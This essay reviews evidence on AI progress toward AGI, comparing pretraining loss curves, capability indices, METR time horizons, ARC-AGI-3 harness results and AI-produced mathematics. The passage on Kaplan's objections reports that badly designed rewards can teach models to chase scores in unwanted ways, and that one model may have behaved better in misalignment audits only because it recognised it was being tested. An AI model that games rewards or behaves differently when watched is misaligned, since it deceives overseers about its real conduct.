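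The second step of the inference to AGI depends on this last kind of prediction, because it assumes that models will gain whatever abilities they still lack, such as judging which research problem is worth a year's work, at a loss developers can afford to reach. But the inability to make such predictions also undermines confident claims that language models will never do something. GPT-3's researchers had a plausible explanation for its failure on Word in Context, and a larger model of the same kind proved them wrong.

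Forecasters can still reduce the uncertainty by looking for rare successes. A model that completes a ten-step task once in a thousand attempts gets each step right about half the time, and researchers can track that rate as models grow. If a model fails all thousand attempts, researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether it is close to succeeding or has not begun to learn.

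## Whether loss and capability scores measure the same progress

The studies of emergence relied on small or old models because developers kept the losses of their best models secret. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki released OpenAI's losses, going back to GPT-3.5. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study behind Kaplan's law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by releasing Anthropic's. Outsiders could now compare leading models' losses with their scores on capability tests, and the two have changed at very different rates.

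### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI measured each model's loss after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning, using a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had held back from training. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news. These numbers can't be meaningfully compared with Chinchilla's 1.92, because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

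Small differences in loss compound over a passage. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that it typically gives the correct token a probability of 37 percent, while the later model's loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent. Over twenty tokens, the later model gives the actual code about 100 times as much probability as GPT-3.5 did.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 nats per token. A model with a loss of 0.693 is, on average, as uncertain about each token as about a coin toss, but that level has no special mathematical significance. This range is also unrelated to the 0.7 that Gwern took as human-level prediction, because Gwern used bits per character of English, while OpenAI uses nats per token of code. If a token has about four characters, 0.7 nats per token is about 0.25 bits per character.

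Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the method used to fit the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

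Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3.

The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation of what he had been saying for a year. They do show that pretraining had not reached its limit. But OpenAI's losses looked flat in late 2025, so it was reasonable to suspect a plateau then. Nearly three years of flat losses turned out to be poor evidence that the method was exhausted, so nine months of steep improvement may be equally poor evidence about the next three years.

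### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The decline may be steep because AI has begun to speed up the research itself. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and OpenAI's researchers use similar tools. If this is the cause, the decline should stay steep or get steeper as the tools improve.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed a more ordinary explanation for the bend in the curve. gw noted that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That model came out close to the bend. OpenAI then had enough spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. On this account, people did the research at the usual pace, but the results arrived together. gw doesn't claim to know whether this is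 true, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

The two accounts lead to different forecasts. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the bend reflects a backlog, the decline should return to roughly that rate. OpenAI has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the pace since February, nine months at the long-run average, and a year and a half at the pace before the bend.

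Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, because it did not stall as OpenAI's did. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average decline of 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, later reached 0.237, a somewhat faster decline. The rate doubles only if one includes an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.225, which exaggerates the change because the earlier points are models that Anthropic had already prepared for release. METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It added that part of the contrast may come from how flat OpenAI's curve was beforehand.

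This favours gw's explanation for much of OpenAI's bend. If AI assistance were the main cause, Anthropic's curve would probably bend about as sharply, since METR found that AI was speeding up research there a great deal. But the companies measure loss on different text and in different units, and there are only a few data points from each, so a mixture of causes is still possible.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artifact. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so a test on code could exaggerate their improvement. OpenAI also concedes that its sample is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 openly available models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which suggests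 that testing on code rather than other text matters little. Those were other companies' models, though. OpenAI could answer Ord directly by publishing its own models' losses on prose.

A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. GPT-4o uses a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, which tends to make tokens longer and harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, a model that predicted the same code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, pretraining improved more between 2023 and 2024 than the curve shows, and the later acceleration was smaller.

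Larger training runs do not explain most of Anthropic's progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another contributor to the 2020 study, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, often much less. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a model from 2025. Kaplan says algorithmic progress now dominates, so the size of a training run is a much worse guide to a model's ability than the model's loss is. Developers still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. But the formula named after Kaplan relates loss to the compute used in the final training run, and at his company loss has been falling mainly for other reasons.

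### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Pachocki argues that loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that it is an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. His evidence sets losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

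| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
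| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | Anthropic | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses are comparable only between models from the same company, while the scores are roughly comparable between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. However, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in public configurations.

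GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are reasoning models. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. Reinforcement learning may then raise those abilities well above the minimum.

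Loss doesn't capture this because researchers calculate it by having the model predict the next token immediately, whereas a reasoning model gains its advantage by writing thousands of tokens before it answers. OpenAI found that letting a model reason first does not reduce its loss. It also found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Loss therefore seems to track what a model can do without reasoning first, while the index also includes what it can do when it reasons before answering.

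Loss matches the scores in the table more closely when similar models are compared. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores ten points higher. When any two of the seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards are compared, the one with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception is the unreleased model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Opus 5.5 came out a month later, so it may have had better reinforcement learning.

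Even then, the same fall in loss does not always come with the same gain in points. As loss fell by 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rose by ten points. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have come with a gain of about 50 points, before counting any improvement in reinforcement learning, but the actual gain was 27.

Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress statistically. He used the base model's loss and the release date to predict the index scores of the 19 open reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Together these accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The uncertainty range for that share is 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading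 closed models. Still, in both his result and Kaplan's figures, each kind of training accounts for a large share of the progress.

### METR's explanation for the missing bend

METR found no break in Epoch AI's index or in its own METR Capability Index to match the sevenfold acceleration in loss, though one should be easy to see if loss contributes about half of all progress. In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation: models differ both in their loss and in how well they use extra output tokens, and both indices let models use as many tokens as are helpful. The balance between these two factors has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

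Suppose better use of output tokens added 12 points a year to the index in 2024 and 2025, while lower loss added 2, and these amounts then swapped. The index would rise by 14 points a year throughout, even though the slope of the loss curve changed sharply.

The explanation fits the history of OpenAI's models well, since loss was nearly flat while the company was learning to train reasoning models. Its weakness is that it requires progress in using tokens to have slowed just as progress in pretraining sped up. That timing is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because forecasters had expected gains from reinforcement learning to slow around 2026, once it took up a large share of compute, and a company with limited staff and chips may also move them from one kind of work to the other. Techkoll points out that METR calls the explanation only a possible one and reviews such notes less thoroughly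 than its reports. Scoring the same models with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens would be one test. If the note is right, the trend in those scores should bend in early 2026, as the trend in loss did.

### Kaplan's objections to loss as a limit

Pachocki published the curve partly to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss. The table illustrates Kaplan's first objection, since a limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

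Ivanov's second point is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their products. They could change how they reduce the learning rate at the end of training, add other objectives, or stop fitting the model to the format of the test data. None of this need weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers do not pay for low loss. As an extreme example, Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

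Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to seek a high score in unwanted ways. Among four Claude models given the same later training, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misalignment in automated audits, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, according to 机器之心. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason.

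The second objection matters less to forecasters than to regulators. Nobody had a reason to inflate these losses before November 2026, so the losses in the historical curves probably weren't inflated. If governments or companies adopt limits on loss, later figures will be harder to trust, and forecasters will lose some of the best data for extending the curves.

### Which abilities appear at which loss

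Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superhuman AI for more than twenty years, said in response to OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis (quoted in Mowshowitz).

It is a little unfair if taken literally, because OpenAI had never published the axis, which depends on a private collection of code, so nobody outside the company could have made such a prediction. People inside may have made some without publishing them. But forecasters did have public measures of loss, and they did no better at predicting GPT-3's abilities or the threshold that Du and colleagues found.

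Pachocki linked a loss of 0.76 to mathematical ability after the results had come in. He also forecast "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. This names a level in advance, which most people have not done, but "transformative capabilities" could describe almost any impressive result. To make the forecast testable, he would need to name a few tasks that no model can yet do and the loss at which a model should first do one of them.

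Such a forecast would also have to specify the later training. The model that produced the mathematics had a base loss of 0.76, followed by a great deal of reinforcement learning. If o1 could outscore GPT-4o by 15 points at the same loss, there is little reason to think that a loss of 0.76 is enough by itself for original mathematics. A model with better reinforcement learning might have produced it at 0.80, and a model with none might not produce it even at 0.76.

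Yudkowsky's remark is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know which abilities the next fall in loss will bring. It's still reasonable to expect some, because abilities have appeared as loss fell, with those people find easier generally coming first. The second step in the inference to AGI therefore has about as much support as it had from the small-model studies.

### How Epoch AI's index works

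If loss leaves out half of the progress, a capability index might seem the better guide. Single benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because early models all score near zero on them and later ones all score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 benchmarks together to compare around 200 models. Their method comes from item response theory, which designers of exams use to compare people who have answered different questions. It assumes that

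score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. If a model's capability equals the difficulty, it scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, two units above 88 percent and three units above 95 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together.

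The units of the capability scale are set by convention. On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, which was also the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI has since changed the scale so that scores are around 150, and the best models have lately gained roughly 14 to 17 points a year, depending on the models and dates used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the rate of improvement rose by 90 percent in April 2024 and connects the increase with reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

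Ho and colleagues also used the index to measure algorithmic progress. Each year, developers needed about a sixth of the previous year's training compute to reach the same capability. This reduction of 0.78 orders of magnitude a year is nearly three times the rate that Patel and Han measured in small pretraining experiments. The index includes gains from training after pretraining, so it shows faster efficiency progress than pretraining alone would.

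The acceleration in the combined trend hides differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) observed in late 2026 that each company's rate of improvement had roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist questions why the second doubling should be attributed to AI coding agents, since large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year late would explain it equally well.

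This explanation is a serious rival to METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. If coding agents were the main cause, OpenAI's capability scores should have sped up a second time at about the same time, but they didn't. However, OpenAI's loss fell much faster from early 2026, so whether its research sped up again depends on whether one trusts loss or capability scores. METR also saw internal evidence that was unavailable to nostalgebraist.

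The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can optimise for particular tests, few tests are as messy as real work, and scores vary with the testing conditions. Because the index gives each model a single number, it also hides uneven ability. A model that is excellent at programming and very poor at managing a project could have the same score as one that is fairly good at both.

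### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in a familiar unit, time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time skilled people need for software tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes those people two hours. This does not mean that the model works for two hours or that it can replace a person for that long.

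To estimate a model's time horizon, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the time people take. Growth in horizons rose from threefold to tenfold a year, which means the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to under four. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a smaller acceleration of 40 percent, starting in October 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title.

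METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, some of which were estimates because nobody had finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

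The time a task takes humans may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

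### Whether the vertical axis means anything

The index and time horizons could show the same progress even though their charts look very different. The index has risen along nearly straight lines, with a change of slope, while time horizons in hours have curved steeply upwards. If the index rises by 14 points in the time it takes horizons to grow tenfold, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 4.2 points, so a straight line on the index chart is an exponential curve on the horizon chart.

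The general objection is that test scores only rank models. The finishing order of a race shows who was fastest but not by how much. Likewise, if a set of capability scores puts models in the right order, so does the square or the exponential of those scores. "Progress is linear" and "progress is exponential" can then both be true of the same models. The straight lines in arguments for AGI may result from the choice of scale, as would the equal steps in Aschenbrenner's school-age chart and Altman's rule that intelligence is the logarithm of resources.

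Epoch AI's index measures distances between models, but those distances depend on an assumed S-curve relating capability to benchmark score. On that curve, a rise from 27 to 50 percent counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88 percent on any benchmark with the same slope. Another curve might fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. People also design benchmarks to distinguish the models of their day, so a change in how they write tests could look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

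The choice of scale affects forecasts. Suppose a model's horizon grew from one hour to ten in the past year. If it keeps growing tenfold a year, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 2.3 years. If it grows by nine hours a year, a straight line on an ordinary scale, it will take 221 years.

Defenders of the charts can reasonably reply that horizons have grown by a roughly constant factor for years, so anyone who forecast a constant increase in hours would have been wrong every time. If past trends were simple on a given scale, that is some reason to trust it for short forecasts. Distances on the index also have a definite meaning, since with a slope of 1, each unit multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by 2.7, whether its starting score is weak or strong. But a model's odds of passing a test need not rise at the same rate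 as its ability to do a job.

A change of scale cannot explain everything on these charts. Smoothly stretching an axis can straighten a gentle curve, but it cannot remove a sharp corner. If loss and the index were the same quantity on two different scales, the February 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss would also appear in the index, and it does not. GPT-4.5 and o3 are clearer evidence, because the two measures rank them in opposite orders and stretching an axis cannot reverse a ranking. Loss and capability scores therefore differ in what they measure, not just in their units.

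Some critics go further and argue that intelligence is a collection of different skills rather than a quantity, so asking how much of it a model has is like asking how much better a surgeon is than a novelist. The main reply is that benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, as people's scores on different mental tests do, and one number summarises them fairly well. This is good evidence about the benchmarks but weaker evidence about intelligence, because developers try to improve on all the popular tests at once, and skills that nobody tests could lag behind without affecting that number.

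Denying that intelligence is a single quantity would not rule out AGI, which can be defined as a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work of skilled people. Employers could test for that one job at a time, without measuring intelligence. But if there is no single quantity, no curve can show how far a model is from AGI. A model that scores 186 on the index could be close to AGI in most kinds of work and nowhere near it in the rest.

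## Whether the gains reach beyond the training data

Because a single score can hide such gaps, researchers look for them by testing models on tasks unlike anything in the training data. The third step of the inference requires that models' abilities add up to general intelligence. They may do so if models can handle these unfamiliar tasks, but otherwise higher scores on familiar ones will not be enough.

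### The sceptical prediction

*ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC tests, described the reasoning of leading models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". If this is right, a model will do well on tasks whose solutions are in its training data or close to it, and badly on everything else. More data would widen the range of tasks it does well on but would not remove the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected much the same in 2024.

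The prediction is hard to test because developers keep their training data secret, and because a sceptic can stretch "close" to cover any success. Open mathematical problems avoid most of this difficulty, since a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knew when its training ended. New games with unstated rules also help, because the player has to work out the rules during the test. Repeated success at both would refute the prediction as stated, though not the weaker claim that models can combine known ideas in new ways but never produce a new one.

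### Open problems in mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), an introduction to a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, counts the result among the significant contributions that AI has made autonomously.

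On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which extend the idea of a matrix to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. A square matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows always maps some smaller subspace into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same is true of every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the most familiar space of this kind. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

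Both results refute a general statement by finding an exception, but djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found no evidence that AI is mostly good at searching for exceptions. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. In the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the past decade.

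djbinder reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. This is the most famous result of the year, but because a mathematician took part, it is less clear evidence of what a model can do by itself than the unit distance result.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them on 6 October. The model fully solved 63 percent of these, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Its complete solutions cover 6 percent of the problems attempted. For 42 percent of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three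 papers and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

These results refute the strong version of the sceptical prediction. If it were true, we would expect a success rate near zero on problems that specialists had failed to solve, but the rate was 6 percent. A lucky overlap with the training data can't explain this, because the problems came from most broad areas of mathematics.

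The weaker version needs more care. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first impressions of the October release. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, recognised his own technique, which replaces a geometric object with one from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's model had used it in what he called "deeply creative solutions" to two very different problems. The technique was already published, so the model may well have learned it from the literature, but applying it to these problems was new.

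Someone who holds the weaker view can cite Sauer's example, but it applies to people too. Sauer introduced it with a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. If using a known technique where nobody expected it is mere recombination, then so is a good deal of the best human research. AGI as most people define it has to match an ordinary skilled professional, not Einstein, so sceptics would have to identify a kind of originality that is rarer than the kind in Sauer's example but that ordinary professional work still requires.

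In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a former research mathematician, follows the geometer Bill Thurston in arguing that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. One of Bessis's best results takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are even easier. On this view, much of the achievement is finding the right concepts, which nobody sets as a problem. The 2026 results show that models can answer questions mathematicians have already stated, but they are much weaker evidence that models can work out which questions to ask or which definitions to introduce.

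Proofs also don't show that a model could do other jobs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understood them.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, measures how well an agent learns an unfamiliar task. It has 135 game-like environments, divided into public, semi-private and private sets, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It gets no rules, no stated goal and no points for partial progress. It has to try things, guess what the cells represent and how to win, and revise its guesses when they are wrong.

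According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions the agent took with the number people needed when they first played the game. People can solve every game, and a score of 100 percent means that the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. An agent that wins by trying millions of moves, the way AlphaStar learned StarCraft, therefore scores almost nothing.

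At launch the best leading model scored 0.51 percent. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent, and later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and formulated its own equations for reflections. Then came GPT-6 Astra in September. The scores since then depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game:

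| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures come from ARC Prize's results and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the context window. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost $26,098 and its best adapter run cost $18,817. More reasoning made the standard runs cheaper because the model needed fewer actions. At medium effort, the run cost $48,090 and the model scored only 38.6 percent.

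The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its best standard score. The headline exaggerates a little, since a harness cannot solve a game without a capable model, but memory clearly matters more here than reasoning effort. Zeng and colleagues found an even larger effect on the public games without changing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on them in the official test and 95.4 percent with a harness that made it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. However, they reran the games on which it scored below 80 and kept the better result, and designers can adjust a harness to public games, which they can't do with private ones.

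ARC Prize says the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and reports their scores separately. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats every model alike. For comparing AI with people, the adapter seems at least as fair, because human players aren't made to forget the reasoning behind each move. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Models learned new games faster than most people do in the same year that ARC Prize described them as limited to what their knowledge covers.

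This evidence is limited in two ways. The games use only what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, which makes them fair to people everywhere but also simple. A player can learn one quickly, while a new job involves thousands of facts and many colleagues. Developers also had months to build practice games in the same format, and training on those could make a model better at exploring such games without making it better at exploring anything else.

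The scores of smaller models give some reason to worry that the gains may not reach beyond the training data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5 percent on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and they score 83.9 and 81.7 percent on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the same organisation designed to test a related ability, Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4 percent and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6 percent. Inkling 2 Small's skill with the puzzles did not carry over to the games, although anyone who treated the puzzles as a measure of general reasoning would have expected the two models to do about equally well. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap.

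Factors other than size also contribute to the gains. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.6 percent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition with an openly available model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. The agents learned each game only by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices, none sufficient alone. A believer in scaling can answer that the model came from a large training run. Still, a careful engineer could use a modest model to achieve much of the gain that one might have credited to bigger models.

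### Where performance is uneven

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that challenge professional mathematicians. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary work on a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The tests differ in difficulty, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but a person who could solve the mathematics would rarely fail more than a quarter of the time at tasks in spreadsheets and web browsers.

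Language models are weaker still at physical control. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). A year or two earlier it would have been surprising that a language model could do this at all, so the result supports the claims that abilities spread and that they do so unevenly.

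Learning on the job is harder to measure. The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses provide some evidence, because the standard one puts a model in the position of an employee who starts each shift with only their notes. GPT-6.2 Astra loses about 30 points when it can't keep its hidden reasoning, which suggests that it is not very good at deciding what to write down. Developers can avoid the problem in an hour-long game by preserving everything, but they can't do that over months of employment, at least with current methods, so a model would have to choose the right lessons to keep. GPT-5.6 Sol had a more extreme version of the same problem. It did badly at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness,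 which had been discarding the model's reasoning.

There is little good evidence about long, open-ended work. The site that published Faisal's article reported in December that AI agents had run fifteen real businesses for 77 hours and that all fifteen businesses had lost money. Three days is too short to judge a business, even one run by people. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that users reported failures by GPT-6.2 Astra in the same week as its perfect score. Such complaints show that the model is fallible, but not how often it fails or whether a skilled person would have done better.

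### Whether mathematics is a special case

The mathematical results may preview what will happen in every other field. Proving a theorem takes planning, judgement about which approach is promising, and persistence when an approach fails, and so does most skilled work. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers lean towards this view and think that the mathematical proofs and success at ARC-AGI-3 both draw on the ability to acquire goals, plan, remember and explore.

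The competing explanation is that mathematics suits current methods unusually well because answers can be checked. Checking helps in two ways. During training, it lets developers reward correct answers automatically, millions of times. After training, it lets users discard wrong answers. A model that finds a correct proof in 1 percent of attempts has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker will identify it. Without a checker, the user would have about five correct proofs among the 500 and no way to tell which they were.

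OpenAI's October release benefited from the same kind of filtering, except that the successes were selected from many problems instead of many attempts. Results on 9 percent of 4,000 problems were enough to make it a historic day for mathematics, because the other 91 percent used only computing time. An adviser whose advice was sound 9 percent of the time would do a company far more harm than good if the company couldn't tell which advice was sound.

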